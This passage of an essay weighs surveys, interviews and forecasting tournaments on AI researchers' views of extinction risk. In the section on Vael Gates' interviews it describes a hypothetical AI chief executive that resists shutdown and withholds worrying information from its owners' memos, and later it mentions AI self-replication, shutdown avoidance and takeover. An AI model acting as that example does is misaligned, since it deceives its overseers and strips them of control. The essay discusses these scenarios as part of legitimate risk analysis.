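Field also found that people who knew more about AI safety tended to be more worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of everyone else. Among those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% believed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers.

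Some of these gaps are unreliable because they rest on so few people. About 23 respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 29% of them is about seven people, so chance alone could easily produce the difference from 41%. The gap for scalable oversight is too large to explain that way, but it partly reflects who Field recruited. The safety researchers' average scores are all whole numbers of sevenths, which implies that seven of them answered these questions. Their average of 1.29 out of 5 on the off-switch statement is too low for any of them to have agreed with it. If all seven knew scalable oversight well, removing them raises the 15% to about 21%, which leaves a weaker link.

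Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, the case for discounting sceptical AI researchers' opinions would be much stronger, because most of these researchers would change their minds once they had read the literature. We can roughly check this by looking at how researchers respond when somebody explains the arguments to them.

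### What researchers say when they hear the arguments

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. About three quarters had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates then explained two arguments and asked the researchers what they thought of them.

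Both arguments involved an imaginary AI chief executive. In one, its owners tell it to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or running out of money. Nobody knows how to express these wishes precisely enough in mathematics, so the AI pursues a slightly different goal. In the other, the AI notices that its plans fail whenever people shut it down. Its owners require a one-page memo before they approve anything, so it leaves out whatever might worry them. It avoids being shut down only because that helps with its other goals, not because it has a survival instinct.

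Fifty-five of the 97 accepted the first argument at some point in the conversation, and 55 accepted the second. Of the 56 or so who had never heard of AI alignment, 30 accepted the first argument, which is only slightly below the rate among those who had heard of it. More than a third of the people who already knew of alignment didn't accept the argument. These results are some evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity explains most scepticism.

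Those who rejected the arguments often said that developers would solve such problems in the normal course of their work, that tests would catch them before release, or that nobody would give an AI that kind of goal. These objections are substantive, and some draw on experience of building AI. But they also depend on companies testing carefully and acting on the results, and building AI doesn't teach people whether companies will do that.

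Many of the opinions were evidently new. At least 18 people called the first argument valid at one point in the interview and invalid at another. When Gates wrote to most of the interviewees five or six months later, 51% of those who replied said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. Gates didn't ask whether they had become more or less worried. All these counts are approximate, because one person who knew who had said what sorted most of the answers into categories, and nobody fully double-checked the results.

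Field later used 42 of the transcripts to write the survey's statements about AI, with a language model extracting the main objections.

In its 2016 survey, Katja Grace's team asked researchers how far concerns about AI risk come from misunderstandings of AI research. Grace reported for AI Impacts in 2017 that 118 researchers answered, and most thought the concerns were largely due to misunderstandings. Seventy-four also described the misunderstandings, and Grace combined the most common complaints into a single view. According to this view, AI looks impressive in a few examples, but those examples are a large fraction of everything it can do, and it often fails at slight variations on them. Somebody also has to specify every problem very precisely. On this view, even a machine that could go out into the world and live successfully as a rat is wildly ambitious, and human-level AI is unimaginably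 far away.

Other complaints were about unemployment, or AI ruling or fighting people. Grace was less troubled by those, because they are about social consequences that the relevant social scientists haven't settled either. Grace also admitted that the question was too broad. "People's concerns" could mean a computer scientist's worry about badly specified goals or a reporter's worry about killer sex robots, and the two probably involve different mistakes.

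The complaint that AI was narrow was fair in 2016, and researchers were in a good position to make it. But anyone who was unworried for that reason should have become more worried as the leading companies began to build general-purpose systems. It is worth asking researchers who have been unworried since 2016 what their reason was then and whether it has changed. If their original reason no longer applies but their conclusion is the same, they probably weren't relying on that reason.

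### Who studies the risk, and who builds AI

Even if familiarity with AI risk is strongly linked to concern about it, this could be because studying the risk shows people that the danger is real, or because people who already think it is real choose to study it.

Religion is the standard example of how selection can skew expert opinion. Most of the obvious experts on God's existence, the people who have spent their careers on the arguments, are believers. In *Is my view contrarian?*, Muehlhauser argues that someone who doesn't believe in God is unlikely to devote a career to arcane proofs of God's existence, so nearly all of these specialists believed before they knew the arguments. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* reports a survey of philosophers in which 70% of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents. It argues that the best-informed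 opinions tend to be the ones that selection has distorted most.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 1,000 people finish a degree in AI and 100 of them are worried about extinction. Half of the worried graduates become safety researchers, and so do 1% of the unworried ones. That makes 59 safety researchers, of whom 50 (85%) are worried. Of the 941 who build AI instead, 50 (5%) are worried. A journalist could report that 85% of the people who study the risk are worried about it, even though none of them has learned anything about it since graduating.

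Selection moved the builders only from 10% to 5%, but it moved the safety researchers from 10% to 85%. The safety researchers moved further because a small field that attracts people with one opinion can fill up with them, while the large group they leave hardly changes. So if all you know is that a small group of specialists agrees, it makes sense to discount their agreement more than the opinion of the wider profession.

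*The Paradox of Expert Opinion* argues that selection would occur even if everyone were perfectly rational. Researchers come across different evidence by luck, and those who see evidence for a theory will think it more worthwhile to study, so they are more likely to enter the field. One reader objected that rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions can't go on disagreeing (a theorem of the game theorist Robert Aumann). The reply was that researchers would have to exchange beliefs faster than they form new ones, which no group of researchers does.

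A better objection is to the comparison with religion. Parents teach children about God long before the children can assess an argument, but as a reader of Muehlhauser's post pointed out, hardly anyone teaches a five-year-old to fear badly designed AI. People usually have to hear the arguments first, so the arguments may be why they believe in the risk. Another reader replied that people learn the fear from the *Terminator* and *Matrix* films. That reply seems weak for specialists, because they worry about a system that competently pursues the wrong goal, and the films are mostly about robots that hate people.

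Given this disagreement, it is useful to ask what any specialist believed before studying the subject. If a safety researcher was already worried at fifteen, their worry now is little evidence of what the research shows. *Facing AI Extinction* is by a researcher who changed their mind after a decade in the field. That change is better evidence, though people who change their minds are also more likely to write articles about it.

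The same reasoning applies to the people who build AI, since someone who thinks it has a good chance of killing everyone has a strong reason not to take a job building it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the study of a Harvard audience, acknowledges that career selection could lower AI researchers' estimates of the risk. Resignations can have the same effect. When Coxon left Anthropic, the average level of worry among its employees fell very slightly. Selection can also affect forecasters, because one who came to believe that AI was likely to cause a catastrophe might well give up general forecasting to work on AI safety.

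There are exceptions on both sides. Some people join AI companies because they are worried and hope to make the systems safer, and some safety researchers chose the field because they find the technical problems interesting. Nobody has a good measure of how strong these effects are, so we can't correct survey results for them, but we can look for evidence that doesn't depend on who chose which career.

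### Opinions before and after exposure

The simplest such evidence comes from asking the same people their views before and after they hear the arguments. The Harvard study did this in March 2026 at an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

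*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* could match the before and after answers of 89 people. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The increase depended heavily on how much people already knew. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the subject before the event, nine gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, two gave a lower answer and none gave a higher one.

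This shows that a talk can make newcomers more concerned, but a skilled speaker might have been just as persuasive about homeopathy. The people who knew the subject best had presumably heard the arguments already, which may be why their views hardly changed. Two experts out of ten is also far too few to show that experts find the case unconvincing. Soares and Kestin both wrote the study and appeared on the stage, and they acknowledge that people who have just heard a warning may feel some pressure to report a higher number.

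Another result conflicts with Field's. Before the talk, people who knew a lot about AI risk and people who knew little gave similar estimates. This is probably mostly because of who came. Someone who knows little about AI risk but spends an evening hearing about it is likely to be unusually worried already, so knowledge and estimates could be linked among people in general even if they weren't in this audience.

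A stronger method is to choose at random who studies what. Field tried a very small version by assigning each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings had about the same effect as the fourth reading.

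Field takes this as a sign that people hold worldviews that a reading does little to change. That is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that sceptics are mainly unfamiliar with the literature. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people got past it, or about 22 for each text, so the result is weak evidence about whether longer study would change people's views.

A randomized trial would better test whether studying AI risk makes researchers more worried about it. You could recruit a few hundred AI researchers and pay a randomly chosen half to spend three months studying the risk, with reading lists from both sides. If the two halves gave similar estimates at the end, that would suggest that most of the link between familiarity and concern comes from who chooses to study the risk. If the half that studied ended up more worried, studying would have caused the difference,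 although the literature might still be persuasive and wrong.

### Eight weeks of structured argument

The closest thing to such a trial took place in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and asked them to work out why, an approach called adversarial collaboration. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in an earlier tournament had hardly moved either side.

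Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The eleven people in the "concerned" group were all specialists, and were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls.

| Median for each group | Sceptics | Concerned |
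|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

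The concerned group moved much further than the sceptics in percentage points, but the two moves were about the same size in odds. The concerned group's odds fell by a quarter and the sceptics' rose by a fifth. A sceptic would still need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to get from 0.12% to the concerned group's 20%. Some of the movement wasn't due to argument. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

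The sceptics spent 80 hours on the question, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Eighty hours doesn't make anyone a specialist, but it is probably far more than most AI researchers have spent on the subject, so the project counts against the idea that sceptics are merely uninformed. It can't show how study affects a typical person's views, however, because the institute chose participants for their strong opinions. Some reluctance to change sides is also normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had taken part in such projects on other subjects. About 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and for the rest it was complicated.

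*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the two sides agreed very capable AI was coming this century. They disagreed about how long it would then take to become far more capable than people in every domain, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill every living human, and how well society would respond. Building AI doesn't teach people about most of these parts of the risk.

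The two sides had deeper differences over what they treated as the normal course of events. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that when humans arrived on most continents, large mammals there often went extinct as a result. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

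The institute had hoped to find "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The answer was expected to reduce the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical worrier only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Progress in many AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI mattered even less, though people often argue about them.

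Part of the gap may come from how the project defined a catastrophe. It counted only extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. That excludes a future in which billions of people live permanently under the control of machines, which AI Impacts' question about disempowerment would include. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of harms over 1,000 years, the medians were only ten points apart. Some of the sceptics also considered their own numbers alarming, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

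The second premise, that AI researchers haven't studied AI risk, is mostly true, and it is a reason to give their answers less weight. But we can't infer from it how their views would change if they did study the risk. Anyone who says "they would agree with me if they had read the arguments" has to explain why nine superforecasters spent weeks reading the arguments and barely changed their forecasts.

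### Pay, status and loyalty

Many people skip straight to asking who benefits, which is better left until last because it is very easy to find a motive for any opinion. AI companies profit if the public thinks AI is safe, so we can dismiss researchers who are calm. They also profit if investors think AI is immensely powerful, so we can dismiss researchers who warn of danger as salespeople. If the same salary explains both opinions, it can't help us decide between them, so an accusation of bias is useful only if it predicts something we can check.

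If AI researchers ignore extinction for the same financial reason that oil companies preferred not to discuss carbon dioxide, people whose income depends most directly on selling AI should be the least worried. The surveys show little sign of this. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers in industry and academia gave the same median estimate, 5%. In Field's survey, industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics that the risks are overstated (an average of 3.57 out of 5 against 3.27), but the industry average appears to come from only 14 people. Those industry respondents agreed less than academics, and even less than safety researchers, that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

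This isn't conclusive, because many academics hope for a job or a grant from an AI company. People in a profession might also avoid a subject just because their colleagues don't mention it, and that habit can last for years without anyone being paid to maintain it. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the questions that would most have changed each group's mind was whether their own peers had changed theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants would mostly have taken this as a sign of new information, but an outside observer couldn't distinguish that from loyalty to the group.

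Safety researchers have a stake in the opposite answer. If AI turned out to be harmless, there would be much less reason to fund their work, and some of them would lose their standing as people who saw the danger first. Their defenders reply that safety research is not a good way to get rich and that people with these skills can easily find other jobs in AI. This addresses money and job security better than status, because someone who has publicly warned about extinction for fifteen years would find it painful to admit a mistake.

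People's motives matter most when they speak against their own interests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI company employees rarely warn the public because they could lose their jobs. The probability that an employee warns is 0.10 if AI is dangerous and 0.01 if it isn't. For a campaigner against AI, the corresponding probabilities are 0.90 and 0.80.

| Speaker and behaviour | Probability if dangerous | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Belief in danger, from 50% |
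|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee warns | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 | 91% |
| Employee says nothing | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 48% |
| Campaigner warns | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.1 | 53% |
| Campaigner says AI is safe after all | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 33% |

The employee's warning is strong evidence, but their silence is almost worthless as evidence that the risk is low. There is some reason to think that real employees stay silent even when they are worried. In 2024, 13 people signed a letter from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. The campaigner's reassurance would be stronger evidence than their warning, so a safety researcher who announces that the danger is smaller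 than they used to think deserves close attention.

The ratio of 10 applies to an employee picked at random. If the company has 5,000 employees, we should expect about 50 warnings even if AI is safe, and about 500 if it is dangerous. A journalist could find one frightened employee in either case, so a single resignation like Coxon's is much weaker evidence than the table suggests. Knowing how many employees have spoken out, and what proportion of the staff they are, is more informative.

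### The letter from AI company staff

Many of them did speak out in July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the leading AI companies, had 1,171 signatures within about a day of publication and soon passed 1,200. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The statement describes a "real risk" that automated AI research will speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow the most advanced work.

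This is hard to explain as ordinary hype, because a company that only wanted to make its products sound powerful would have little reason to ask governments for a way to hold them back. Fortune also found the list striking, given that the industry is under enormous commercial pressure to keep building.

But the signers risked less than it might appear. The letter asks for the *ability* to slow down, without asking anyone to do so yet. A slowdown that applied to every company would roughly preserve their relative positions, and might even protect the leaders. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, so their staff were hardly defying their employers. The letter is therefore weaker evidence than 1,171 separate resignations would have been. It also gives no probability of catastrophe, and we can't treat it as a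 survey without knowing how many employees saw it and decided not to sign.

The letter helps answer one common argument, that AI developers can't believe their own warnings because they keep building. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. A company that stopped alone would lose its business while its rivals carried on, so it might continue even if its staff believed that everyone should slow down. We would therefore expect roughly the same behavior from developers whether or not they believed their warnings.

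The signatories' sincerity doesn't make them right, just as risking his job to warn about the climate doesn't make a sailor an expert on it. The personal comments under *Pacing the Frontier* cover some things that AI researchers are well placed to know and some that they aren't. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that the world is in a "deadly race" and must coordinate to survive, a claim that depends as much on how governments and rival companies behave as on AI. Matthew Rahtz of Google reports that the recent pace of progress has been a shock, and he is well placed to judge it because he has spent three years evaluating what AI can do.

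Stephanie Chan, also of Google, similarly admits to still being surprised by how fast AI advances, even after a decade in the field and repeated revisions to the predictions. This is good evidence that progress has been fast, and a reason to ask how much to trust the next prediction.

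## Check how well AI researchers have forecast AI

Someone who keeps being surprised by AI, as Stephanie Chan admits she is, could still forecast it better than everyone else. To find out, we have to compare old forecasts with what happened. Nobody can do this for extinction, but AI researchers have also predicted when AI would manage tasks such as winning at poker and solving famous problems in mathematics, and we can now check several of those predictions.

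### When experience improves judgement

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting experts' mistakes, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein studied experts who made good decisions under pressure. They began working together expecting to disagree about intuition, but found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they conclude that people develop skilled intuition only if their environment contains reliable signs of what is about to happen and they have had enough practice and feedback to learn those signs.

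Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, partly from signs not yet described in the medical literature. Stock-pickers fail the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, traders would already have moved it. Firefighters usually meet both, but someone who has fought hundreds of house fires has had no chance to learn how a skyscraper burns when the heat shielding on its supports is damaged. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that this kind of expertise develops only under specifiable conditions.

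A person can meet the conditions for one question but not for another. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. Auditors may judge a company's accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly, and weather forecasters are better at predicting rain than hail. AI researchers soon find out whether a training method works, but they wait years for feedback on how fast the whole field is moving and get none on extinction. People learn little from feedback that takes years unless they wrote down a forecast and went back to it.

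The lack of feedback is a good reason to give no special weight to an AI researcher's gut feeling about extinction, though the feeling could still be right. The same applies to the intuitions of AI safety researchers and superforecasters, who have had no such feedback either. Explicit reasoning can still be useful without that feedback. Engineers, for example, can calculate what load would bring down a new bridge without watching it fall, because they have a theory that other people have tested on other bridges. Nobody has such a well-tested theory of advanced AI, but a listener can still go through a researcher's argument step by step.

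A researcher's confidence is weak evidence that their forecast is accurate. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt sure of them. Kahneman and Klein explain that people tend to feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is poor. Someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone, or certain that it won't, may feel that way only because their information is consistent.

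The best-known study of experts' long-range forecasts is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Kahneman and Klein, Tetlock's highly educated experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term forecasts of political events. Kahneman and Klein blame the subject more than the experts, because they think large-scale history is too complex for anyone to forecast. Their example is that the twentieth century would surely have been very different, in ways nobody can specify, if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

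Big Think points out that Tetlock's findings about politics may not carry over to AI. Progress in AI is probably easier to forecast than politics, since computing power and test scores often follow a trend for years. But whether a government would deploy a dangerous system, or cooperate with its rivals to stop one, is a political question, and an AI researcher who answers it is in much the same position as Tetlock's experts.

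### Forecasts for particular tasks

Katja Grace's surveys asked AI researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year, even if none chose to. Slate Star Codex gives the 2016 answers as numbers of years, and Grace and colleagues give the task wording and the 2023 results.

| Task | Survey | Date for a 50% chance | What happened |
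|---|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of the game Angry Birds better than the best human players | 2016 | 2019 | Late: people were still winning the annual contest against machines in 2019 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | 2020 | About on time: the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors | 2016 | 2026 | Early: GPT-4 could do this in 2023 |
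| "Routinely and autonomously" prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and think up the theorems too | 2016 | 2060s | Early: AI was proving theorems of this standard by 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, "without more input from humans" | 2023 | After 2033 | Early: September 2026 |
| Build a website that handles payments, including the security, from a set of specifications | 2023 | By 2028 | Early or on time: coding agents could do this by 2026 |

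In 2023 the researchers expected 33 of the survey's 39 tasks to be feasible within ten years. One of the six exceptions was solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize. Less than three years later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

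The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute affects whether AI met the condition "without more input from humans", but a forecast later than 2033 is very hard to defend whoever is right. The forecast for the theorem-proving task is more open to dispute, because that task also requires AI to choose the theorems and to do all this routinely, but a date in the 2060s now looks far too late.

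Overall, researchers expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, especially in language and mathematics. But the table probably exaggerates their error. If AI has already done a task forecast for the 2060s, we know in 2026 that the forecast was too late, but we can't yet tell which forecasts for future dates were too early, and AI may still do some of the tasks expected in the 2030s later than forecast. The four early results are also closer to one big surprise than to four, since much the same advance in language models produced them all. The late result is debatable too, because the best-resourced laboratories never put much effort into Angry Birds, and one of them might have met the 2019 date if it had tried.

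Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, respondents in the later surveys gave later dates for 15 and earlier dates for only three. This doesn't necessarily mean that researchers were far too optimistic in 2016, because AI Impacts kept asking how far in the future each task lay, even when AI might already have done it. If people in 2016 expected a task by 2020, and AI did it in 2019, respondents in 2023 could still only give a date from 2023 onwards. The forecast would appear to have moved later even though the original was good.

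That explanation doesn't work for surgeons, because respondents in 2016 didn't expect surgery to be automated until well into the future. The dates for surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople all moved later in the surveys after 2016, which suggests that later respondents thought those jobs were harder to automate than the 2016 respondents had. Only the date for AI researchers, the fourth job in the survey, moved earlier.

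In 2016, respondents expected their own job to be automated last of all the tasks and occupations on the list, in about 80 years. Slate Star Codex suggests that they knew in detail how hard AI research is, but imagined that writing a bestseller took little more than being good with words. If so, expertise in building AI can distort a forecast as well as inform it. By 2026, METR found that AI had considerably sped up research at Anthropic. AI was still far from replacing the researchers, but the speedup makes a date in the 2090s hard to defend.

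If experience in AI taught people to forecast it, we might expect veterans and newcomers to give different dates. In the 2023 survey, neither the number of years people had spent in their field nor how often others had cited them made a significant difference to when they expected HLMI. Where they had taken their first degree did make a significant difference, with people who had studied in Asia expecting HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. These two groups can't both have the best date, although veterans and newcomers could both be right.

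About 200 of the more than 2,700 respondents also gave lower probabilities for later deadlines. These answers can't be right, because if there is a 30% chance that AI will do something by 2033, the chance by 2043 must be at least 30%. Some of these people apparently thought their three probabilities should add up to 100%. Grace and colleagues removed the answers. They describe their respondents as experts in AI research, "not AI forecasting".

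### A tournament for experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to 80 experts and 89 superforecasters in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October, just before the launch of ChatGPT. The experts had studied AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. The 172 questions had deadlines ranging from 2024 to 2100.

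Participants made forecasts on their own and then in teams, where they tried to persuade one another. The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward the most accurate people, so it tested a substitute, offering bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

| Event by 2100 | Median for experts | Median for superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
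| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humans within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Humans go extinct from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| A catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The first two rows compare the superforecasters with AI specialists, and the last two compare them with experts from all the fields. People sometimes quote the 6% and 1% as the chance of extinction from AI, but those figures are double the experts' estimate for AI and nearly triple the superforecasters'.

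The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts and superforecasters were further apart on AI than on any other danger. That is true in percentage points, but the ratio between their estimates was similar for AI and nuclear war. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by nuclear war, the experts' median was 0.55% and the superforecasters' was 0.074%, a ratio of about seven. So compared with the experts, the superforecasters weren't much more sceptical about AI than about nuclear war.

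Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This could be reasonable, since someone who thinks governments handle crises badly should worry about all three. But participants' estimates for AI could also depend partly on how dangerous they think the world is in general. If so, we learn less about AI from those estimates.

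Selection may also explain some of the gap between the groups. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The institute found it hard to recruit experts, and 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement suggested that joining a forecasting tournament is natural for a superforecaster but strange for a busy academic. The academics who accept may be unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. Nobody tested the participants' personalities, so this is a guess.

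Four months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants and with money on offer for persuading others. Some participants' accounts suggest that the two sides may not have heard each other's best arguments. They argued in written comment threads, often waited more than a week for a reply, and had trouble following notes that other people had written in a hurry. One remembered a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and another had wanted to set up calls to work out why people disagreed. The adversarial collaboration of 2023 did include calls, and its two sides still disagreed widely, so it is better evidence that the disagreement is hard to resolve.

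### The first scores

By September 2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. Three of the four AI questions were about scores on standard tests for AI models, called benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long passages). The fourth was about AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which it did in July 2025.

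| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The last column is a likelihood ratio. If you had been equally inclined to trust either group on the pace of AI, the gold medal alone should have moved you to about 79% in favour of the experts. It would be a mistake to multiply all four ratios, which would give about 65 and make you almost certain, because a person who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have got all four questions wrong for the same reason. The experts didn't do well either, since they gave what happened a probability of less than half every time.

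The experts' advantage also disappeared on other subjects. Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median was $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million.

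So the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did on both subjects, but were closer to the truth only on AI. Two subjects are too few to tell whether AI specialists understood their field better, or whether specialists generally expect their own technology to advance quickly and AI happened to do so.

Individual participants in both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile. But the participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The questions somewhat favored these rules, since many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Still, when an AI researcher gives you a date, it is worth asking how and why it differs from the date you would get by extending the trend.

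The institute checked whether participants who were more accurate on short-run questions were also more or less worried about long-term risks. A link in either direction would have been a reason to lean towards the more accurate participants' side on extinction, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. This undermines both the claim that good forecasters have shown AI to be safe and the claim that people who were right about AI progress have shown it to be dangerous. But only some of the 38 questions were about AI, so the test could have missed a link between worry about AI and accuracy on the AI questions.

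Forecasters with excellent records also disagree with one another. Samotsvety, a small team that has done very well in forecasting competitions, gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe prevented people from building it. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. A takeover might not kill that many people, but this difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

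The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress matter somewhat for their estimate of the risk, because if very capable AI arrives sooner than they thought, it has more time before 2100 to cause a catastrophe. When the institute asked them to assume that general or economically transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI more than quadrupled. Four times their 0.38% estimate is about 1.5%, half of the experts' 3%. Correcting the superforecasters' dates would therefore remove a good part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

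The Forecasting Research Institute is building a better record. On 10 November 2025 it launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy for new forecasts roughly every month. The members will get regular feedback about AI in particular, which is much closer to what Kahneman and Klein think people need in order to learn. Once enough forecasts have come due, the institute can check whether the members who are most accurate about AI are also more worried about it.

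### Individuals against pooled forecasts

Much of superforecasters' reputation comes from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Big Think reports that they beat the experts, including intelligence analysts with access to classified data, four years in a row. It attributes their success to habits such as thinking in probabilities and revising forecasts when they get new evidence.

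Critics reply that the most commonly cited comparison was unfair because it combined the two groups' forecasts differently. The superforecasters' team used a carefully designed algorithm. The analysts used a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome and the price serves as the forecast, but few of them traded in it. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well. The critics therefore attribute much of the superforecasters' apparent advantage to the algorithm.

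The results of the 2022 tournament support the critics. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. That is more than five times the largest difference between any two groups of participants, which was 0.18 standard deviations and could be due to chance. The median forecast of 89 superforecasters should therefore be more accurate than the opinion of one famous AI researcher, even if the researcher is as good a forecaster as they are.

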